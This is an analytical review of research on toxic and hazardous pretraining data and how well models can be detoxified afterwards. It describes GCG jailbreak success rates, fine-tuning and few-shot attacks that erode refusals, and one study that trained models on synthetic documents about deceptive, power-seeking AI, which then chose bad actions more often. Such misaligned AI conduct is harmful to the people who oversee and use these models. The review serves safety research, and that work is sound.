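| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed much more toxicity from the toxic-trained model than from the clean one, but mainly because there was more to remove. At the 10% dose, the toxic-trained model's ToxiGen score fell by 11.88 points and the clean model's by 2.13, which left them only 1.65 points apart. If the scores are percentages of 3,000 outputs, that gap is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be noise. The 2.22-point gap on RealToxicityPrompts is somewhat more convincing. Li and colleagues are right that toxicity was easier to remove from the toxic-trained model, but a user would hardly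 notice a difference between the two models after fine-tuning.

DPO provides the strongest evidence in the experiment. After DPO, the model pretrained with the 10% dose of toxic text was 29% less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen and 56% less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Their losses were nearly equal, at 2.73 for the toxic-trained model and 2.71 for the clean one, so the objection about unequal damage doesn't apply. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO also reduced the toxic-trained model's toxicity more than medium steering did, with about half the increase in loss.

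Li and colleagues don't explain why the benefit was so much larger under DPO than under fine-tuning. The reason may be that fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate good answers, while DPO also lowers the probability of rejected ones, which might help more if the model already represents toxicity clearly. This is a guess, because most rejected answers in a general preference dataset are just less helpful, and few are abusive.

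Another problem with the baseline is that DPO barely improved the clean model, lowering its ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 38.86. Lee and colleagues had cut GPT-2's toxicity by more than half with DPO, using preference pairs they made for that purpose. With suitable preference data, a developer could probably make a clean model much less toxic than the one in this experiment. Li and colleagues did not test whether the toxic-trained model would improve as much with such data and remain less toxic, or whether both models would end up with so little toxicity that the pretraining data no longer mattered.

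### Is 10% the right amount?

With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the share of toxic text in pretraining rose to 10%, then increased again but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models of this size and advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

The fine-tuning and DPO results suggest a broader range of good doses. After either method, toxicity was lowest at 15% on ToxiGen and at 10% on RealToxicityPrompts, and the two doses differed by less than 0.6 points. Even at 20%, every score was better than with no 4chan text. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model because it did best on ToxiGen and then reported its ToxiGen results, which makes that dose look slightly better than it is. Nobody has explained why toxicity rises again at higher doses. Li and colleagues suggest only that too much toxic data may make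 toxicity harder to steer, and they leave the relationship between dose and steerability to future work.

A developer who stopped filtering would not reach 10% toxic data. Gehman and colleagues estimated that between 2% and 4% of the documents in GPT-2's training data and a replica of it were toxic. The closest proportion tested in this experiment was 5%, which gave about half the benefit of 10% under DPO. Even 5% is a generous comparison, because a web page that a classifier flags as toxic may contain only one abusive comment, while a 4chan thread may be abusive throughout.

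Reaching 10% on purpose would be difficult in a large training run. Olmo 3's developers used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, and 10% of that is 590 billion, about 100 times the largest amount of 4chan text that Li and colleagues used. Groeneveld and colleagues list only 80 billion tokens of Reddit text, toxic or otherwise, in the collection their models' training data came from.

Adding so much may be unnecessary if the effect depends on the number of toxic examples a model sees rather than their share of the data. The only controlled evidence comes from image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) put the same 96,000 unsafe images into collections of 7.94 million and 1 million images, and trained a model on each for the same number of steps. The model trained on the larger collection produced unsafe images for 20.6% of test prompts, most of them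 adversarial, and the other model did so for 26.2%. In a separate run, they doubled the length of training without changing the share of unsafe images, and the rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. If the benefit Li and colleagues found also depends on share, reproducing it in a large model will take a lot of toxic text.

### The test with adversarial prompts

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining makes a model more resistant to attack. They used GCG, an automated method that uses a model's weights to find a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They ran it on 200 requests and counted how often it succeeded.

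| Model | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

They conclude that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to such attacks, but the evidence is weak. With steering, the attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests against the clean model and 77 of 200 against the toxic-trained one. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.385 × 0.615/200), or about 4.9 percentage points. The difference of 7.5 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. The attacks probably used the same requests for both models, so a request-by-request comparison might give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only the totals.

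Here too, strong steering damaged the toxic-trained model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A model that gets worse at writing in general also gets worse at writing harmful answers, so this damage may explain some of the toxic-trained model's apparent resistance. Steering clearly helped, since it roughly halved the attack success rate for both models, but how much the 4chan text contributed is uncertain.

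### What else could explain the results?

Li and colleagues held the amount of C4 constant, so the models trained on toxic text saw more text in total, about 10% more for the model with 10% toxic data. They checked whether this affected MMLU scores by comparing models after equal numbers of tokens, but they did not repeat the check for toxicity. The larger amount of text is unlikely to explain much of the halving in toxicity after DPO, because the 10% model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary web pages and no better on average across eight standard benchmarks.

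The benefit may also have come from something about 4chan other than its toxicity, which is harder to rule out. 4chan posts are short, informal and conversational, and many are about politics, while C4 consists mostly of ordinary web pages. Pretraining on millions of arguments might change how a model responds to preference training even if the arguments were polite. The researchers could have tested this by adding the same amount of text from a well-moderated forum, but they did not.

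*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) shows how useful such a control can be. The researchers trained very small language models on a collection in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences made the models much less biased and slightly worse at their tasks. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the drop in bias came from removing toxicity rather than from having less data. The study measured bias right after pretraining, so it neither supports nor contradicts Li and colleagues on what happens after alignment.

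Using a single forum also limits how far the results generalise. Toxic text on the wider web includes harassment in comment sections, hateful jokes and calmly worded bigotry, often on pages that are otherwise harmless. In this experiment, nearly all the toxic text came from 4chan, whose distinctive style may have made toxicity unusually easy for a model to separate from everything else. However, the toxic-trained models also did better on ToxiGen prompts, which rarely contain slurs and read very differently from 4chan posts. This suggests that the models had learned more than 4chan's common insults.

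All the toxicity scores came from Perspective API, and no human raters checked the output. Welbl and colleagues found that people judged many high-scoring passages from a heavily filtered model to be harmless, so small differences between models with low scores may not mean much. A large difference, such as the one after DPO, is much harder to attribute to the classifier, because it scored both models' output in the same way.

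Li and colleagues tested small models and one source of toxic text. Preference training worked much better after toxic pretraining, prompting worked better, and supervised fine-tuning worked about equally well. These results support a narrower conclusion than the "definitive answer" they say their work gives on whether to filter toxic data, and a narrower one than their plain-language summary, which describes the toxic-trained models as safer with their abilities intact.

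### Later evidence

No direct replication or published critique of the experiment appears to exist as of December 2026. A replication would take fairly little compute, since each model trained in less than 12 hours on 16 processors. It would need a new toxicity classifier once Perspective API closes at the end of the month.

The closest later result, from *Alignment Pretraining*, concerns a different kind of bad text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text. For one model, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or otherwise misbehave, which made up about 1% of the training data. They tested the models on thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between a good and a bad action. Before post-training, the model with the extra documents chose the bad action 51% of the time on questions related to those documents, compared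 with 45% for the ordinary model. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, the model with the extra documents chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described.

The similarity is encouraging, especially since these models were larger and trained on about 20 times as much text, but the reversal may have a different cause. The model's rate of bad choices had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, before any fine-tuning or DPO, although the proportion of bad documents in its training data had not changed. The researchers could not explain this. They also trained only one model of each kind, and in some other versions, where they added the bad documents later, the harm persisted after post-training. Training on documents about AI systems behaving well was far more effective. With a system prompt asking for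 good behaviour, a model trained on those documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Friedrich and colleagues compared four main image generators, each trained on about 8 million images, and found that the one pretrained without unsafe images was still the safest after further training. They fine-tuned all their models on attractive images that four safety classifiers had rated as entirely safe, and every model then produced more unsafe images than before. Among the four, the model pretrained without unsafe images had the largest increase, from 16.6% to 25.3% of its outputs. The gap between it and the model pretrained on the most unsafe images narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points.

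This is a reason not to assume that every kind of later training will turn exposure to bad data into an advantage. It is weaker evidence against Li and colleagues' main result, because the fine-tuning was meant to make images more attractive and gave the models no examples of what to avoid. The share of unsafe training data was also significantly related only to the rate of sexual images, not to the rate of hateful ones. Friedrich and colleagues did not test preference training, where Li and colleagues found the clearest benefit.

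## Why would seeing more toxic text make toxicity easier to remove?

Li and colleagues propose that a model which has seen little toxic text stores toxicity in a direction it also uses for unrelated concepts, so developers cannot suppress toxicity without disturbing those concepts. More toxic text would give toxicity a more separate direction. Experiments on very small networks support the general idea. The evidence from language models is much weaker, because Li and colleagues measured how easily probes could detect toxicity in their models, but not how much toxicity overlapped with other concepts.

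### More concepts than dimensions

A language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it with a network that had to compress five features, or properties of its input, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

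Overlap between features causes errors. Suppose the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Whenever the first feature appears alone, the network gets a reading of 0.5 for the second instead of 0, a squared error of 0.25. If the first feature appears in one text in 10,000, this adds 0.000025 to the average error. If it appears in one text in ten, it adds 0.025, a thousand times as much. Because training reduces the average error, it does far more to reduce overlap for common features than for rare ones.

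*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that common features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones tend to share. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) observed this in networks that stored 1,000 features of varying frequency, where the most frequent features were nearly at right angles to each other and the rarer ones overlapped more. If toxicity behaves like these features, adding toxic text to the training data should make toxicity's direction overlap less with those of other concepts, and filtering it out should increase the overlap.

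### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. The absolute value matters because steering away from toxicity also disturbs a concept that points the opposite way. In the pentagon, the cosine is 0.31 between neighbouring directions and −0.81 between the others, so every feature's entanglement is 0.81.

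A result called the Welch bound sets a minimum for the worst overlap. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of

√[ (N − M) / ((N − 1) × M) ]

or more. For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. In practice the worst overlap must be somewhat higher, because, as Liu and colleagues explain, real-valued directions can reach the bound only if N is at most M(M + 1)/2, which is 10 here. The bound applies to the worst pair, so one feature can still be at a right angle to all the others if the others crowd together more closely.

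Suppose a developer steers by 8 units along the toxicity direction. If an unrelated concept's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with it, that concept shifts by 6.4 units. If the cosine is 0.43, the concept shifts by 3.4 units, and the developer could steer by about 15 units before doing the same damage as in the first case.

These numbers fit a tiny network better than a real one. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√M, which is about 0.03 for a width of 1,024. Liu and colleagues examined the vectors for output tokens in four families of open models and found typical overlaps of roughly this size. Li and colleagues steered individual attention heads, which have fewer dimensions. If 16 heads divide a width of 1,024 equally, each has 64 dimensions and the bound is about 0.125. Steering by 8 units would then shift a typical unrelated concept by about 1 unit, but concepts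 related to toxicity could shift much more.

### The toy experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether more data reduces entanglement by training small transformers with only four dimensions on sequences from three Markov chains. A Markov chain picks each symbol based on the previous one. The chains used the same four symbols but followed different rules, so one might repeat A, B, C, D and another A, C, B, D. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues counted each sequence as a feature, for 12 features in total. They made one chain rare, then increased its share of the data in steps, training ten networks with different random seeds at each step.

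As the rare features' share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward the common features' average of about 0.8. The theory predicts this fall, but the total drop was small. Entanglement cannot exceed 1, so it fell by at most about 0.2. In the steering example, that would reduce the largest shift in an unrelated concept from at most 8 units to 6.4. The common features also remained far above the theoretical minimum of 0.43. The experiment therefore suggests that a very rare feature can become about as separate as a common one, but not that it can become more separate than that.

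Results like this also depend on the network's design. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that whether features share dimensions depends on their distribution, the activation function and the training objective.

Real concepts also tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress records of which words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often appeared together ended up with similar directions. This overlap helped the network because the presence of "December", for instance, makes "Christmas" more likely. By the same logic, a model that reads millions of abusive posts about politics and ethnic groups might move its direction for toxicity closer to its directions for those subjects, even as it separates toxicity from other subjects.

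### What changed in the language models

Li and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in their language models by comparing the one trained without 4chan text with the one trained on 25% 4chan text. They tested each attention head's toxicity probe on the fifth of the labelled ToxiGen statements that they had not used to fit it. The average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained on 4chan, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.18. That model also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which matters because the steering method uses only the 30 best heads.

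They also fitted probes to the activations between layers and listed the 50 tokens in the model's vocabulary closest to the best toxicity direction. By their count, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the toxic-trained one. This is weak evidence, since the counts are small and depend on judgement. Both lists are mostly fragments and ordinary words. The toxic-trained model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "nearby" and "corrected". It also includes "Jew" and "Jews", which may mean the toxicity direction overlaps with mentions of a group that 4chan users often attack. Steering away from toxicity could then make the model less likely to mention Jewish people at all, much as some toxicity filters remove harmless text about minorities.

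A clear toxicity direction doesn't seem to require 10% toxic text. Lee and colleagues made a similar list of tokens for GPT-2, and nearly all the tokens at the top were obscenities, even though only about 4% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic. The two lists are not directly comparable because the probes and models differed.

Li and colleagues conclude that the toy result carries over to their language models, but in those models they measured probe accuracy, not entanglement. A probe could be perfectly accurate even if steering along its direction also suppressed anger, slang or politics. To measure entanglement in a real model, researchers would need to know the directions of its other concepts, and they can't list all of those concepts.

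### Can so small a gain explain so large a change?

Weak steering cut toxicity on ToxiGen by two thirds in the model trained on 10% toxic text, but by only an eighth in the clean model. A one-point improvement in average probe accuracy seems far too small to explain this gap. If toxic and harmless texts form two bell curves of equal width, their averages are 1.68 standard deviations apart when a probe is right 80% of the time and 1.76 apart when it is right 81% of the time. The steering method also moves activations by a set number of standard deviations, so the extra 0.08 should make little difference.

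The heads that matter may have improved by more than the average, though. If the whole gain came from the best 30 of the 384 heads, those heads would be about 12 points more accurate (0.9 × 384 ÷ 30), which could make a real difference to steering. Their actual gain is probably somewhere between 0.9 and 12 points, but Li and colleagues don't report the average accuracy of the heads they steered.

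Other research supports a link between clear representations and successful steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering worked better on datasets where the steering direction separated the two kinds of examples more clearly. But steering still moved 29% to 43% of all samples the wrong way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how closely concepts' representations line up with the model's output, across 24 families of concepts in five models. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. However, these studies mostly compare different concepts or datasets, some of which are hardly steerable, so they don't show how much steering improves when one concept's representation becomes slightly clearer.

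A head may also have an accurate toxicity probe but little influence on whether the model writes toxic text. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected heads by estimating whether each was both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. This reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods they compared it with.

The link between entanglement and side effects is uncertain too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether the cosine between two steering directions predicts how much steering one behaviour changes another. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation on behaviours not used in the fitting. One reason is that a cosine is the same in both orders, while side effects are often lopsided. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, strengthening the first behaviour might strengthen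 the second, but strengthening the second would weaken the first. The calculation with 8 units of steering gives only the immediate change in a model's activations, which later layers can amplify, cancel or reverse.

Li and colleagues' results only partly fit the theory. If toxicity were less entangled in the toxic-trained model, steering at a given strength should damage its general ability less. Instead, weak steering damaged both models equally, and strong steering damaged the toxic-trained model more. But steering did remove more toxicity from that model for each unit of damage, as the theory predicts. The models also kept getting better at identifying toxic text as the share of 4chan text rose to 25%, yet steering worked best at 10%, so a clearer concept of toxicity can't be the only thing that determines how well steering works.

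### Evidence on frequency

The best independent evidence that frequent concepts are easier to edit comes from factual knowledge. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen relations, such as a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they fitted a linear formula that approximates how the model gets from the subject to the answer. They then tested whether they could use the formula to change an answer, for instance by editing the representation of Miles Davis so that the model predicted "guitar" instead of "trumpet". This is close to steering, which also requires a change to the activations to have the intended effect.

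The edits worked much better for relations whose subjects and answers often appeared together in the training data (correlation 0.82). They succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. These thresholds were the same early and late in pretraining.

Li and colleagues present their work as an extension of this finding, but the finding doesn't clearly support a dose of 10%. Their clean model read about 20 billion tokens. If one token in a thousand came from toxic text, the model would have seen 20 million tokens of it, far more than a few thousand examples. Toxicity is a much broader concept than a capital city and may need many more examples, but the research on facts can't show how many. The lower thresholds for the two larger models suggest that a large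 model might need less toxic text, although Merullo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about size from three models.

Their evidence is also correlational, because they counted how often facts appeared in existing training data rather than changing the frequencies. Some rare facts were exceptions. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, even though a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Yet edits to these facts worked only 44% of the time, so a model can recall facts well without representing them in a form that is easy to edit.

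### How preference training suppresses toxicity

A clearer toxicity direction might explain why steering works, but DPO changes the model's weights without using a direction chosen by the researcher. Lee and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 suggests how DPO could still be related to such a direction. Each layer of GPT-2 contains 4,096 units. Each unit has a key, which determines the activations it responds to, and a value, which it adds to the activations when it responds. Lee and colleagues identified 128 units whose values pointed in the toxic direction and made insults or obscenities more likely.

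DPO left these units in place, but many tiny changes elsewhere in the model together shifted its activations away from the patterns those units respond to. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic units by ten, the average toxicity score returned to 0.458, about what it had been before DPO. The model's fluency did not decline.

If pretraining on 4chan concentrates toxic output in a few strong units, a small shift could bypass most of it, which would help explain why DPO worked so well on the toxic-trained model. If so, even after DPO the model would still contain everything it needed to write abuse. This explanation is speculative, because Li and colleagues did not repeat the analysis on their own models.

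*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* takes the opposite approach. In it, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to detect toxic text from a model's activations, while training the model to make its activations for toxic and harmless text indistinguishable to the classifier. On GPT-2 Small, this lowered toxicity on toxic prompts from the training task to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO, and the result was harder to reverse with further training. A model can therefore avoid toxic output without clearly distinguishing toxic from harmless text internally. A clear distinction might still help at the start, since the classifier has to detect the difference before the model can learn to remove it.

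### Recognising harm is not the same as avoiding it

A model could represent toxicity perfectly and still write toxic text. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it along different directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing how harmful they represented the request to be.

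Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found that models can comply with harmful requests even when their internal activations still distinguish those requests from harmless ones. They fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test, but probes on their later layers could still rank a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. The researchers fitted new probes after the fine-tuning, so the information was still present, but the models may no longer have used it in the same way.

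*SafeDepth* (2026) found a similar gap within a single response. A probe at layer 16 could already identify harmful requests well, but skipping one later layer changed six refusals into harmful answers. Evaluations that record only whether a model refused don't measure whether it recognized the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, therefore scores recognition and refusal separately. It uses the term "blind refusal" for a model that declines without showing that it understood the danger.

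These studies concern harmful requests rather than rude language, but they suggest that toxic pretraining may help a model recognise toxicity, and that prompting, steering or preference training is still needed to turn that recognition into better behaviour. This fits the finding that models trained on toxic text were more toxic until someone intervened. Other changes to pretraining may also make recognition clearer. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that probes also separate safe from harmful examples more cleanly when developers introduce safety measures, such as rephrasing harmful content, earlier in pretraining.

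### Rival explanations

Something other than entanglement may explain the benefit. It could come from the extra text used to train the models on toxic data, or from 4chan's conversational language. 4chan's style may also be so distinctive that the models learned to recognise the forum, and the interventions mainly steered them away from it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training models on four mixtures with the same total number of tokens. One would contain only C4. The other three would each be 90% C4 and 10% text from another source: polite arguments from a moderated forum, 4chan posts, or toxic text from many websites. All the models would then go through the same post-training.

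| If the benefit comes from | Mixtures that should end up less toxic than C4 alone |
|---|---|
| More text | None, because the totals are equal |
| More varied, conversational language | All three |
| 4chan's distinctive style | 4chan only |
| Toxic content | 4chan and toxic text from many websites |

Five training runs on each mixture, with models as small as those Li and colleagues used, would take under 4,000 processor-hours and show how much the results vary by chance.

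Another explanation, specific to preference training, is that a model that often produces toxic text might give DPO a stronger contrast between good and bad answers. Because the toxic-trained model started out more toxic, it could end up less toxic only if DPO reduced its odds of producing toxic text by a larger factor than the other model's. Suppose one model writes something toxic 10% of the time and another 5% of the time. If DPO divides the odds by five in both, the rates fall to about 2.2% and 1.0%, and the first model is still more toxic.

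Researchers could test this by training one copy of each model with DPO on complete preference pairs and another with supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred answers from those pairs. If contrast explains the advantage of toxic pretraining, that advantage should be much larger with DPO. Li and colleagues found a larger advantage with DPO, but they used different data for the two methods. Contrast can't explain why toxic pretraining also helped with prompting, which involves no rejected answers.

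Researchers could test entanglement directly by steering every model down to the same level of toxicity, then measuring what else had changed. They could check whether each model still wrote convincing quarrels in fiction, and whether it discussed religion and politics and mentioned minority groups as often as before. If toxic pretraining gives toxicity a more separate direction, the models trained on more toxic text should change less in these respects.

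## Is a model that never saw harmful text harder to misuse?

It depends on whether the misuse requires knowledge the model lacks. Small models pretrained only on text rated safe complied with harmful requests slightly more often than models pretrained on ordinary web text, after both were trained further on harmless data. But models pretrained without text on hazardous biology knew much less about the subject and were hard to teach it afterwards, even with long training.

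### What school mathematics does to safety training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained a series of models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages, code and mathematics. The models differed in how the researchers had handled the harmful web text. All then received nearly identical post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

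Straight after post-training, the models looked equally safe. They complied with so few requests from four standard test sets that the paper describes their attack success rates as near zero. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and repeated the tests. The problems have nothing to do with safety, but the attack success rate of the model pretrained on unmodified text nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. (A rate that quadruples to 38.8% must have started near 10%, so "near zero" is generous.)

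Other models have this weakness too. Tian and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data made them less safe.

To decide which text was harmful, Maini and colleagues had two classifiers rate each document from 0 (safe for everyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, threats and the like), and kept the higher rating. They then tried several ways of using the text that scored above 0:

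- A language model rewrote documents rated 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts, conversations and other educational formats. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
- Documents rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why.
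- The "moral education" data turned those dialogues into articles about the ethical principle involved.
- For the last version, the researchers inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm.

The marker can also guide the model while it writes. The model keeps several candidate continuations, and at each step the program checks how likely the marker is to come next in each one. It discards the half where the marker is most likely, then chooses among the rest by ordinary probability. If the marker's probabilities for four candidates are 0.30, 0.02, 0.20 and 0.01, the program drops the first and third, even if they are the most natural sentences.

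The table shows the attack success rates after fine-tuning on mathematics. From the third row on, each version adds to the one above it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness markers added, with guided decoding | about 8% |

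Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about 4chan, but the evidence from Maini and colleagues is a single gap of 5 percentage points. If the tests contained 1,000 requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and with 300 requests it would be about 4. Those figures also leave out variation between pretraining runs. The result is good evidence that training only on safe text did not help much, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

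A rating of 0 also excludes far more than toxic text. Under the scoring rules, a document gets at least 1 point for a mild swearword or a passing reference to alcohol, and 2 for a brief mention of political or religious beliefs. The combined classifiers also gave higher ratings to some documents that should have received a 0. A model trained only on text rated 0 has therefore missed a good deal of ordinary adult conversation as well as abuse, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen if a filter removed only the abuse.

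Adding explanations and refusals brought the larger improvements, cutting the rate from 43.8% to 20.0%, even though those models had not read the harmful documents in their original form. This evidence suggests that a model benefits from learning about harmful subjects, but can do so from text that isn't itself abusive. General ability hardly changed, with the four versions the researchers compared averaging between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine standard benchmarks.

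The last step is harder to interpret because it changed both the training data and the way the model writes. But one comparison isolates the timing of the markers. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, almost four times as high as when the model had learned them in pretraining.

### When to introduce the difficult material

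Sam and colleagues varied when they introduced this safety material during pretraining. Each model started on text rated safe. They added the rewritten documents and refusals from the beginning, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, or never. They ran the experiment both with and without harmfulness markers.

The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under standard decoding, which picks each token at random from the few most likely. The base models that started on the safety material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best. With guided decoding, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the method relies on a strong association between the marker and harmful text, and an early start gives the model longer to learn it.

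The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, the automated method that Li and colleagues had used. Under standard decoding, the timing of the safety material made no noticeable difference to the success of these attacks. With guided decoding, the models that started on the safety material at 20% or 60% were much more resistant than those that started at either extreme.

The poor result for safe-only pretraining shows that lessons about harm make a model safer, not that models need to see toxic text. Besides toxic text, the safe-only model had missed all the pretraining examples of refusals and all the explanations of why something is harmful, and the experiment included no model trained on unmodified web text. The only direct comparison between ordinary text and safe text is still the one in the earlier paper, which found a 5-point gap.

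The two papers are not independent either. The five people who wrote the second paper all worked on the first, and they reused its model size, rewritten datasets and post-training recipe. Any peculiarity in how the first team rated or rewrote documents would affect both sets of results.

Sam and colleagues found that models with earlier starts separated safe and harmful text more clearly internally, but the effect was slight in models trained without markers. The model that started at the beginning had the clearest separation but was not the safest under standard decoding, so better recognition of harm did not by itself produce better behaviour.

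The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn general language and facts before it can absorb safety lessons deeply, and that lessons given too early may teach only shallow rules, but they did not test this. Models that started the lessons earlier also read more safety material in total, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so quantity alone cannot explain the pattern.

Safe-only pretraining may also leave a model with less factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the model trained with safety material from the start scored 12.7%, and the safe-only model scored 6.0%. The quality of the rewritten documents may explain part of that gap. The researchers credit it for the better scores of models that were given safety material early. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the two models differed by only about 1 point.

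### A second team tests the same models

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by a different group, attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. It measured how often each model gave harmful answers to 250 requests. The scoring considered both whether the model had tried to comply and whether its answer would have been useful.

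Filtering made the model substantially more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, but slightly more resistant, on average, to fine-tuning on thousands of such examples. The researchers caution that results from models this small may not hold for large ones.

The first result makes sense if filtering removed the model's tendency to write abusive text but not its ability to do so. A few examples in a prompt can show a model what kind of answer the user wants, and a model that writes fluent English needs little more than that to produce abuse. It is less clear why the filtered model was more easily influenced than the unfiltered one. It may have had less practice at recognising such exchanges as harmful, as Maini and colleagues would predict, but the attacks did not test that.

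### Removing hazardous biology

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* produced a very different result. O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering could keep knowledge of biology relevant to weapons out of a model. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them and their developers can't recall the copies.

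The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in midtraining. To find hazardous documents, they compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on dangerous pathogens and related subjects. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The weak filter was the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it deleted only the flagged documents that a classifier also labeled hazardous, about 5% of midtraining documents. Even when the researchers used the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

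The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about topics related to weapons knowledge but less dangerous, rather than on real weapons knowledge. A program that always chose the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set, so they removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model is given each option separately, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability after the question. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

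| Model | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models could not see the options, filtering reduced their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point advantage over guessing (7.6 points with the strong filter and 9 with the weak one). The researchers suspect that the models were still using hints in the options. If so, the test without options is the better measure of what they knew. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge.

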